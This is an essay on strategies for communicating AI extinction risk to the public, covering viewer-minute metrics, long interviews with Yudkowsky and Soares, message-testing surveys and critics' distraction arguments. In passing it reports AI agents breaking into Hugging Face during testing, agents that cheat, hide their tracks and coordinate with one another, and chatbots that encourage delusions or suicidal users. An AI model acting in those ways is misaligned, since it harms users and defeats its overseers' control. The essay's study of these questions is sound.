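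Even if the figures were exact, viewer-minutes might not be the right measure. Michael Dickens, commenting on the estimate, suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. When he redid the ranking by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, against 7 for Miles. Abramovitch asked him in reply when he had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less. Another commenter thought that nobody acts on a thirty-minute video either, and that short clips are useful because they change which videos the viewer is shown next. One reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, whereas donors want to know how many cases of malaria it prevented.

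The Observatory's founder told Abramovitch and Chen that surveys before and after its articles and videos showed an average lasting "conversion rate" of 22 percent, meaning the share of people who changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. From this he calculated a total of 1.8 million conversions, as well as 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He warned that his readership numbers, mostly based on circulation, were probably too high, so the conversion total probably is too. The survey rate may also overstate the effect on ordinary readers, because people who read an article for a survey give it more attention than people who get it with their newspaper.

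Trazzi proposed counting the actions that videos prompt. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which urged viewers throughout to use ControlAI's email tool. At most 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails to representatives, or at least one for every forty views. ControlAI had also worked on a video with Rational Animations, a far more polished channel that had spent about $4.4 million over its lifetime. That video drew 1.4 million views and would have produced 35,000 emails at the smaller channel's rate, but Trazzi believes, from conversations with both organisations, that it led to many fewer emails. He attributes the difference to the request, which was the whole subject of the Siliconversations video and less prominent in the other, though the smaller channel's viewers may also have been keener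 to begin with. The Rational Animations video ranks far higher by viewer-minutes, but a campaigner who believes that politicians act when their voters write to them would rather have funded the Siliconversations video.

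## The case for reaching opinion leaders through long interviews

Some advocates would rather win over a few people whose judgement others trust than pay for millions of views. They particularly value respected interview hosts. An hour or two is long enough to explain an unfamiliar argument, the host can raise a doubtful listener's objections, and the audience includes officials and journalists. In the Swiss survey from the 2022 forum discussion, opinion leaders were less afraid of a superintelligence than the general public, so they may also be the people who most need to hear the argument.

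### From the media to opinion leaders to everyone else

The theory goes back to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whose team questioned 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign to find out how newspapers and radio affected their votes. Few voters switched sides, and people mentioned conversations more often than newspapers or radio. *The People's Choice* (1944) suggested that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow the news closely, and from them to everyone else. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this "two-step flow" in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with roughly 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about whose advice they took on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

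The opinion leaders in Decatur were friends, relatives and neighbours. They came from every social class, and the woman others consulted about films was usually not the one they consulted about politics. In Lazarsfeld and Katz's theory, a famous podcaster is part of the media, and the opinion leader is the listener who brings up the episode at dinner. Campaigners who call the podcaster an opinion leader are stretching the theory, but with some justification, since regular listeners can come to trust a host much as they would a well-read friend. Even so, because every social class has its own opinion leaders, the theory gives no special reason to prefer a host admired by senators over one admired by plumbers.

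The case for reaching opinion leaders through long interviews has to rest on how politics works. In 2023, an interviewer asked Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist with a popular interview podcast, how AI policy gets made. He said that almost nobody reads think tank reports, but a report with seven readers can shape a law if five of them are congressional staff working on the issue. He also described what political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, in which nothing happens for a long time until a crisis makes new things possible. Legislators in a hurry pick up ideas that are already in circulation, from sources they trust. If he is right, an interview could matter in a crisis even after a year with no visible effect.

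J.D. Vance's remarks about *AI 2027* show how this can work. Ross Douthat, another *Times* columnist, interviewed the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, on his podcast in May 2025, and interviewed Vance the same month. Vance told him that he had read the paper but had not listened to the episode, so the podcast didn't introduce him to the idea. But because of the earlier interview, Douthat understood the idea well enough to ask Vance whether the government could pause.

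### Prestige hosts and mass-audience hosts

Klein's listeners include many people who work in politics and the press. Sam Harris, a writer on philosophy and religion, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers at length, also have influence out of proportion to the size of their audiences. Klein himself follows Patel's work, according to the notes to *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*. Joe Rogan, an American comedian, and Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, have much larger and more general audiences. Geoffrey Hinton appeared on Bartlett's show in June 2025, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, appeared on Rogan's in July. If the aim is to tell the whole public, an interview with Rogan is at least as valuable as one with Klein.

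Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concentrated their interviews around the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harris released his conversation with both of them on 16 September 2025, the day the book came out. Klein's interview with Yudkowsky followed on 15 October, and Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking released one with Soares the next day.

In 2026 hosts paid more attention to the dispute itself. *On the Media*, a public radio programme about journalism, covered it in September in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. On 9 October Klein interviewed the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people can learn from how they handled them. On 27 November Patel released a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil.

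Reliable audience figures for single episodes are scarce. Listeners use many apps, a downloaded episode may never be played, and a YouTube count leaves out everyone who listened elsewhere. The host of *The Last Invention* introduced Klein's podcast as one of the ten biggest in the world, but a show's overall ranking doesn't measure how many people heard Yudkowsky on it.

### Klein's interview with Yudkowsky

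In its notes for the episode, The Ezra Klein Show said Yudkowsky was as afraid as anyone could be, called talk of an AI apocalypse "a little passé" and asked why he thought he had not persuaded more people. That is a fair way to introduce him to listeners who have heard the warning before and dismissed it.

*In Defense of Superintelligence*, by the blogger Dotterrer, quotes several of the exchanges. In one, Klein asked how Yudkowsky thinks about what an AI "wants". Yudkowsky replied that he would rather talk about steering, meaning how powerfully a system can push the world towards some outcomes and away from others. A chess engine, for example, steers the board towards positions in which it wins, and it can beat a person whether or not it has desires.

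This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines can't be dangerous because they lack feelings or intentions. But a chess engine steers toward the goal its programmers chose, so a listener could accept this reply and still wonder why a more capable system would steer toward a goal its makers had not chosen.

In a clip in *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, Klein also asked Yudkowsky why he considered a catastrophe so likely. Yudkowsky called it a straight-line extrapolation. He argued that the AI gets what it most wants, that "the thing that it most wants is not us living happily ever after", and that we therefore die.

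That answer relies on the assumption that training will leave the system with aims its makers did not intend, and that the difference will grow as the system becomes more capable. Elsewhere in the interview, Yudkowsky compared people to ants on a building site, which the builders kill without hatred. The comparison helps explain why an indifferent machine would harm anyone, but not why training would produce such a machine, which a listener may doubt because the chatbot on her phone seems to do roughly what she asks.

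Klein appears to have shared that doubt. Several people who heard the whole interview describe him as arguing that developers can already get their systems to behave most of the time and can keep correcting the systems as they improve. One listener who sympathises with Yudkowsky thought the conversation went wrong at this point, about halfway through, because Yudkowsky seemed too disdainful of the idea to engage with it.

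Near the end, Klein asked what Yudkowsky would say to people who think progress is slowing. They were disappointed by GPT-5 and doubted that current methods could produce a superintelligence given the energy and chips required. Yudkowsky joked that he would tell these "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn. He said he had started to worry in 2003, when the leading AI methods did not use neural networks and nobody could train deep ones effectively.

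Dotterrer takes him to mean that his fear never depended on language models, because researchers could still reach superintelligence by another method if those models stall. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport took him to mean that newcomers had no right to join the discussion, though a commenter on the essay told Newport he had misunderstood. The joke made the answer easy to misunderstand. Even on Dotterrer's reading, the answer addresses only half of Klein's question, since a fear that doesn't depend on the method gives no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

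### Two verdicts from sympathetic listeners

People who follow AI risk closely disagreed about the interview on one of their forums. One listener called it close to the ideal Yudkowsky interview for outsiders. The listener thought Klein was sceptical but sympathetic, knew his guest's weaknesses, and covered the important points without getting stuck on any of them. The listener planned to send it to sceptical acquaintances and thought it might have a significant effect if it reached as many people as Klein's interviews usually do.

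Another listener was exasperated for most of the episode. Yudkowsky seemed to answer questions Klein hadn't asked, using analogies with no obvious connection to what Klein had asked. The listener's friend, a fan of Klein's, had said unprompted that he was lost. The listener expected unconvinced people to come away thinking the case was muddled and not worth hearing.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the admirer mostly praised the questions and the critic complained about the answers. A guest can choose an excellent host and still give a poor interview. Dotterrer, who defends Yudkowsky's position, found Klein's questions somewhat meandering and some of the answers inscrutable, so both men may have been partly at fault.

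Other forum users tried to explain what had gone wrong. One pointed out that Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain how training can produce unintended goals, which works only on people who already use evolution to make sense of the world. Another thought he does better in longer interviews, where he has time to find out what the host has misunderstood and build an analogy for it. A third noticed that he had cited a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager as evidence that nobody programs such behaviour, apparently without mentioning that the boy had killed himself. Most people would have mentioned the death, and a parent listening might have found the omission cold.

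Nearly all of these people already knew the argument and were guessing how newcomers would react. Two reports on the forum described actual newcomers. The Klein fan was confused, while someone's girlfriend's boss, who had no fixed opinion beforehand, found the interview convincing.

### Friendlier and more persistent hosts

Harris was already persuaded of the risk and had given a TED talk in 2016 on the danger of losing control of superintelligent machines. The topics Harris (2025) lists in *Can We Survive AI?* for his conversation with Yudkowsky and Soares range from deception in language models to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A host who accepts the premise can cover many topics quickly, and listeners who trust him may give some weight to his trust in the guests. The list also includes the question of why prominent people in technology remain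 sceptical, but it is easier for Yudkowsky and Soares to explain their critics' mistakes to a host who agrees with them than to one who shares the critics' doubts.

Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) shows what a sceptical host can get out of a guest by persisting. Greenberg put much the same objection to Soares four times. He said that today's chatbots seem to be trying to help and that developers have several ways of training them to behave. He saw huge progress in control between GPT-3 and GPT-5, and asked why that shouldn't give people hope.

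Soares first answered that evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them healthy when such food was rare but makes them ill now that they can manufacture it. A small mismatch between what people liked and what was good for them became a large one when they gained new powers. Next he cited chatbots that encourage delusions in vulnerable users, although the same chatbots can answer no when asked whether they should. Then he said that a system trained to look helpful will look helpful, which reveals little about what it would do with more ability.

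When Greenberg asked again, Soares gave an argument that listeners could check for themselves. He described an observer of early humans trying to decide between two theories. One is that these humans care about having as many descendants as possible, and the other is that they care about things that merely happen to produce descendants, and will one day invent birth control. Both theories predict that cleverer early humans will have more children, so observing this doesn't show which is true. Good behaviour from today's chatbots likewise fits both the theory that they care about what we want and the theory that they care about something else that overlaps with it during training. Soares said you have to look at cases where the theories predict different things, and he thinks the chatbots' strange failures are such cases.

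The argument is much clearer than anything in the quoted parts of Klein's interview, but it has a gap. Occasional strange failures would also occur if developers were gradually learning to control their systems and hadn't finished, so the failures help less in deciding between the two theories than Soares suggests. He also offers other support, including theoretical reasons to think that training won't produce the intended goals. It took four attempts and a host who was willing to seem slow to understand, but a listener can at least see what the disagreement is about.

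Specialists were still divided on the same question a year later. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate but found that they agreed on a great deal. Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent, and Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Both thought either number was high enough to demand a serious plan. One of their main remaining disagreements was over how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones are mostly nice.

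An edited programme can avoid some of the hazards of live conversation. The AI researcher Katja Grace had long wanted good short accounts of the danger but kept putting off writing one. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommended a podcast that the NPR journalist Ben Bradford had made from her argument. At 39 minutes, it is shorter than most long interviews, and an editor can cut an analogy that didn't work. But listeners don't get to hear her defend the argument against unexpected questions.

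### What the hosts passed on

If hosts are opinion leaders, an interview's effect depends on what they tell other people afterwards. On *The Last Invention* on 19 December 2025, two months after interviewing Yudkowsky, Klein said that he took the possibility of extinction seriously, but that the most effective way to do so was to focus on something else. He said people were using chatbots to cheat on homework and ask about their personal lives, and he had just used one to plan how to tidy his desk. He thought that as the technology became more familiar, it would seem less plausible that it could kill everybody, even though those who fear extinction had predicted that it would spread everywhere.

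Klein also doubted that an AI would improve itself into a superintelligence overnight, because the idea relies on too many assumptions and ignores how much friction there is in the world. He worried more that people would hand over decisions one by one, each time for a sensible reason, until after a few decades they no longer controlled or understood large parts of their society. If that loss of control were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe. So he accepts something close to the basic risk claim, though he doubts the sudden disaster usually used to illustrate it.

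The interview doesn't seem to have changed Klein's mind much. In 2023 he had already said that "pause, because you're going to kill everybody" would not win a political fight, and that legislators would act after some more ordinary disaster. He also didn't start arguing his guest's case, and The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) gave Narayanan the same platform to argue the opposite. Hosts keep their reputation for fairness by interviewing both sides, and that reputation is a large part of why advocates want to appear.

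A host who disagrees with the people who fear extinction can still press their opponents to answer them. The political scientist Yascha Mounk interviewed Soares on his own podcast and later told another guest, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Soares had seemed too pessimistic about the technology and surprisingly optimistic that public policy could stop it. But after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Mounk put the safety researchers' arguments to a sceptic who placed extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing. In that interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he asked about agents that cheat, hide their tracks and coordinate with one another.

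Long interviews sometimes disturb the host. After a cryptocurrency podcast interviewed Yudkowsky in early 2023, one presenter told the other that he was still dealing with what he had heard, and joked that he would need counselling. Listeners had tuned in for investment advice, and hearing someone like themselves disturbed by the argument may have affected them more than the argument itself.

The most influential people Yudkowsky reached changed his message. The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of the documentary series *Good Robot*, traces how the movement he founded convinced Elon Musk and Sam Altman that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity. They accepted the danger but missed his main point, that nobody should build it yet, and both went on to found AI companies. In Lazarsfeld and Katz's terms, they were opinion leaders who passed on their own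 version of the idea.

### How much people hear, and what it does to them

Long interviews allow time for an argument, but most people who start one on video don't stay for it. One creator reported that viewers watched on average 12 percent of the length of his most viewed podcasts, compared with about 40 percent for a good short video. The podcast still gets more viewing time, since 12 percent of two hours is about 14 minutes and 40 percent of a ten-minute video is four, but its viewers are less likely to hear a whole argument. Someone who watched 12 percent of an hour-long interview would leave after about seven minutes, whereas Yudkowsky's remark about Johnny-come-latelies came an hour into his interview with Klein.

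The figure comes from one creator, and it is only an average. If 12 of every 100 viewers watched the whole interview and the other 88 left at once, the average would also be 12 percent, but those 12 would be well informed. People who listen while driving or washing up may stay longer than people who click on a video. Officials and journalists may read the interviews instead, since the *Times* publishes transcripts of Klein's and reading is faster.

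No published experiment appears to have tested whether a long podcast interview about extinction risk changes listeners' beliefs. Comparing people who heard Klein's interview with people who didn't would not answer the question, because people choose whether to follow Klein, play an episode about AI killing everyone, and finish it. Those who finish were probably more interested or more worried to begin with, and would look more worried in a survey even if the interview had no effect. Many of them could also have read a review of the book or heard its authors on another show in the autumn of 2025.

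Researchers could get around this by inviting a random selection of Klein's subscribers to listen, perhaps for a small payment, and then surveying both the invited and uninvited subscribers, including those who ignored the invitation. Suppose 60 percent of the invited group and 10 percent of the others listened, and the share who called extinction a serious risk was 5 points higher in the invited group. The invitation raised the share who listened by 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of listening on people who listened because they were invited is 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 points, as long as the invitation itself didn't change anyone's mind.

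In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a similar experiment with television, paying a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. The viewers learned things Fox had not covered and changed some of their opinions, but two months later most had returned to their old viewing habits and the effects had largely faded. They had watched CNN for several hours a week for a month, far longer than an interview lasts.

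Even a perfect experiment on listeners would miss much of the effect advocates hope for. If one of Klein's listeners works for a senator and mentions the interview to her, the experiment would not measure its effect on the senator. Researchers would need to ask listeners whom they had talked to and then question those people too, which is roughly what Lazarsfeld and Katz set out to do in Decatur.

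## The case for leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns for government action on extreme AI risks should begin with harms the public already feels, above all threats to jobs and to children. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI might cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it, but they doubt that talking about extinction will make many voters demand those laws.

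The political reasoning of Trippenbach and colleagues is close to ControlAI's. They argue that when few voters care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and they expect that in Washington this will favour speed over safety. By the autumn of 2025, nearly three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. They would therefore use jobs and children to make voters care more about AI, and then use that attention to win general rules for AI companies that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

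### Why extinction may be hard to take in

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect extinction warnings to fail. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention but lead most of them to reject the message.

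This premise has the weakest support. The studies behind it come from other settings, such as advertising and conversations with cancer patients, and the basic effect has proved hard to reproduce. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated a classic experiment in 21 laboratories and found that Americans who had written about their own death defended their country no more than those who had written about watching television.

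The authors' own examples also count against it. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public. They say it succeeded because people knew about Hiroshima and millions had lived through the Second World War. That may be why the danger felt real, but it doesn't explain why viewers put up with being reminded of death. The AI stories they think interested the public most were about suicides.

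Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly shown that people, even highly educated ones, also underestimate exponential growth. If you put one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after it, the last square needs more than nine quintillion grains, which almost nobody guesses. AI that speeds up its own development might improve in a similar way, so Trippenbach and colleagues think a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to most readers. But the bias mainly affects beliefs about speed, so someone who expects steady progress over forty years can still accept the basic risk claim. The bias is also not evidence that AI progress will compound, which Ezra Klein and other doubters question.

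The remaining premise is that people engage poorly with anything they can't relate to themselves. It rests on the self-reference effect, a well-established finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, but remembering something better is far from acting on it politically. Focus groups run by the American research firm Engagious in 2026 give the premise some support. The claim that AI makes people dumber didn't persuade participants who used AI, because they didn't think it was making them dumber.

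Jobs and children don't fit the premise neatly. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) presented survey answers under the heading that other jobs are at risk, "not ours". If people think of job losses as somebody else's problem, their concern about jobs isn't purely personal. Messages about children also came second among people without children in the authors' own test. Perhaps people respond to harms they can easily picture, whoever suffers them. The authors make a similar point about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can easily remember a teenager whose name and photograph they have seen, but they have no example of extinction to recall.

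Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred all of this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to warnings about AI.

### What people search for and worry about

They looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to see whether the warnings had caught the public's interest. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. "AI suicide" drew much more interest, with searches jumping after news of the deaths of a Belgian man, of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida and of 16-year-old Adam Raine in California, all of whom had confided in chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine's death in August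 2025.

Searches are a poor measure of political interest, as the authors partly acknowledge. Someone who reads about a dead teenager can look up a name and a lawsuit, while someone alarmed by a one-sentence statement on extinction might search for Geoffrey Hinton, or worry without searching for anything. The rise in searches for regulation is more relevant, but it happened once, and it doesn't show that the people searching went on to ask for anything.

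In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That may have changed, since just over a third of people in a later 15-country poll put AI development among their top concerns (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). In Seismic's survey, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, found that worry about jobs was even more widespread in Sweden.

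These percentages are weak evidence that jobs and relationships are better subjects than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60 percent of people in various polls also say they worry about losing control of AI. People asked about each danger separately report similar levels of worry about all of them.

The researchers also wanted the survey to identify people likely to act. Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of fifteen questions, and the researchers used a statistical method to sort them into twenty groups with similar answers. They picked out five groups that were civically active and either worried about AI or held jobs exposed to it. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, compared these groups to dry tinder that a single scandal could ignite.

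The paper focuses on two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, are keen users of AI who mostly have mid-level office jobs and are unusually worried about losing them. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older and richer. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about climate change, AI in warfare and the world their descendants will live in. The paper lists AI's existential risks among their concerns, so a campaign aimed at them might have good reason to mention extinction.

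### The message test

The main evidence for leading with jobs and children is an online message test run with 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which of the 18 would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

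Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent therefore saw each of the 18 messages a little over three times on average. Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Unlike ratings out of ten, it prevents respondents from scoring every message equally high.

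A simple way to score a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a test has only four messages, which appear together 200 times. The numbers below are invented.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 80 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Mental health | 60 | 60 | 0 |
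| Inequality | 10 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 50 | 90 | −0.20 |

The scores always add up to zero when messages appear equally often, because every question produces one winner and one loser. A positive or negative score therefore shows how a message compares with the others, not whether it would get people to protest. The scores also hide disagreement. In the example, extinction comes last but wins five times as often as inequality. A party that needs half the electorate would drop it, but a campaign looking for a few thousand committed volunteers might prefer it to inequality, which hardly anyone picked as either winner or loser.

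In the real test, jobs had the highest average score of any theme, followed by children. Scores for messages about children also varied least, so a campaigner could be fairly confident of any of them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

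Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues' abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats the phrase. Other campaigners have since picked up the claim. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist's proposal for a body to research how to talk about AI safety, applies it to every demographic group, though it also points out that this is a single report arguing for one strategy. The youngest group probably contained only a hundred or so respondents, so its result is uncertain, but it matters because young adults are the people a protest movement would most like to recruit.

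The success of the weapons theme also complicates the conclusion, because a weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help would be a catastrophe of a kind few Americans have experienced. The paper suggests that international tension raised the scores, and the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. If this is right, a film and some bad news can make an extreme risk compelling within weeks, which is roughly what advocates of plain warnings hope to achieve.

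Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", and respondents disliked it so much that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was about zero. A badly chosen sentence could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, and a better one might have raised it. The messages were also kept similar in length, which is fair in one sense but suits some subjects better than others. Losing a job needs no explanation, whereas Nate Soares needed four attempts and a patient interviewer to explain why a helpful chatbot might be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

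### From choosing a message to doing something

The respondents only said what would make them act, and people are often wrong about this. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, involving more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, Shreedhar wrote that people had said gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages telling them what to do worked better in the trial. This shows that a campaigner should check a ranking of this kind against behaviour before spending much money on it. The trial was about climate change, not AI, and it doesn't show that extinction warnings would do better than Seismic's test suggests.

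The focus groups raised a similar doubt about jobs. Participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely thought of it as a political matter. Many felt it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So the theme that came first in the test may lead many worried people to retrain but few to write to Congress.

A later British experiment came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur who shares Seismic's view, describes the trial. Participants read about a harm from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants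 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last again, in another country and with a different method, which is the best independent support for Seismic's result. Jobs did much less well than in the American test, and the winner was a theme that Seismic hadn't included. According to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the funding proposal for the research, the lab planned to measure both intentions and actions. The entrepreneur gives one overall figure for the petition, so we can't tell whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others. A score of 14 on an index doesn't mean that 14 percent of them signed. At least one figure in the essay is also unreliable. The essay attributes to Seismic a fall in concern about loss of control from 67 to 36 percent, but Seismic's own paper describes this concern as steady. A message that produces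 little action can still change minds, as experiments with extinction headlines have found.

The entrepreneur sees the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI's march in London drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But the two numbers are hard to compare, because signing a petition takes much less time than marching. The march was also partly about AI's existing harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on those harms, and that the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

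### After the Hugging Face incident

Seismic ran its test nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and gave campaigners a real case to describe.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence of the difference this made. In dial tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear. Engagious held one round in late July and another in August, both with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible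 to them.

Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, children and other current problems, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, then to catastrophe, and ends with proposed laws. This resembles Seismic's advice but keeps extinction in the message. The evidence for the order is thin. Engagious assumed from the start that it needed to begin with current worries, and it doesn't describe a comparison group that heard about catastrophe first. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the subject sounds like science fiction. The account of the break-in probably made a difference, but focus groups can't show how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

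### Whether support won on jobs would carry over

Soares's objection to softened messages applies fully here. Retraining or a tax on automation may satisfy a worker who fears for her job, and barring under-18s from chatbots may satisfy a parent. Neither would then have a reason to keep campaigning.

Trippenbach and colleagues reply that drawing public attention to AI in general creates what they call policy demand. When many groups complain about different harms from the same technology, politicians have reason to pass laws that deal with several at once. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be grouped as "the environment". A legislature that wants to prevent suicides encouraged by chatbots might require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. An agency with the staff and powers to check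 whether a model encourages suicide could later check whether it can help build a weapon.

The authors don't claim that this will happen by itself. Campaigners would have to connect each harm to the need for general rules, and legislators might still stop at age limits and warning labels. Companies might also persuade people that the concern was a moral panic. The authors nonetheless call mobilisation around everyday harms necessary, which goes further than their evidence. They show that extinction warnings had not created a mass movement by late 2025, but many things other than a mass movement can change a law.

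The entrepreneur's best example of a narrow harm leading to broad rules is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The resulting law covers much more than posts about self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it has expanded only to other dangers to users, and nobody has yet used it to restrict what AI companies may train. The entrepreneur admits that the overlap between everyday protections and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of the argument.

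California's record supports both sides. In 2025 its legislature passed a law on companion chatbots and a separate law, SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Public anger about chatbots may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general. But the passage of SB 53 also suggests that legislators will sometimes act on extreme dangers directly.

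Opposition to data centres is the largest test so far of what an indirect coalition can do. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose such projects, and in 2025 local opposition stalled over $156 billion of construction. Most of the opponents object to water use, noise and electricity bills. They are useful allies for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but their opposition may end if a company installs quieter cooling or builds in another county. A 2025 Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence made a similar point about earlier protests over facial recognition, which led some cities to ban the technology but stayed local and didn't grow into a movement about AI's larger risks.

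Even the general rules that Seismic hopes for would leave some dangers unaddressed. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so requiring companies to test models before release would not have prevented the break-in. Incident reporting would at least have alerted the authorities. Participants in Engagious' focus groups supported incident reporting, government safety tests, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and tighter controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That is encouraging for an indirect coalition, but none of these proposals would stop a company from training a superintelligence.

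## The case against giving extinction risk prominent coverage

Critics can object to prominent coverage of extinction risk without deciding whether the risk is real. Legislators can hold only so many hearings on AI, and many critics want them to focus on people AI is already hurting. Some add that the coverage makes AI companies look more powerful than they are, or that rich donors have paid for much of it. Critics can also cite the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

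### Attention for people AI already harms

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against exaggerated claims about AI. In a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, they argued that the real threat comes from products already on sale, which have contributed to wrongful arrests and made it easy to produce fake pornography of real people. They don't believe AI will wipe out humanity, so they think any attention to the idea is wasted. But someone who takes the risk seriously could still worry about neglecting harms that people already face or expect soon. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for exposing racial bias in face-analysis software, said in 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts money and legislators' attention. A *Nature* editorial that year made a similar complaint.

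The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention to present harms. Four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* argued that this is to be expected because people and institutions can attend to only a few things and look to one another to decide which. They are right that attention is limited in this way, but coverage of extinction risk need not displace coverage of present harms. An editor might make room for a story on extinction by dropping one on cryptocurrency, and a reporter hired to cover extinction risk might go on to write about deepfakes.

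How much news coverage extinction risk gets matters here. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported something bad about AI and to sort the harms by type.
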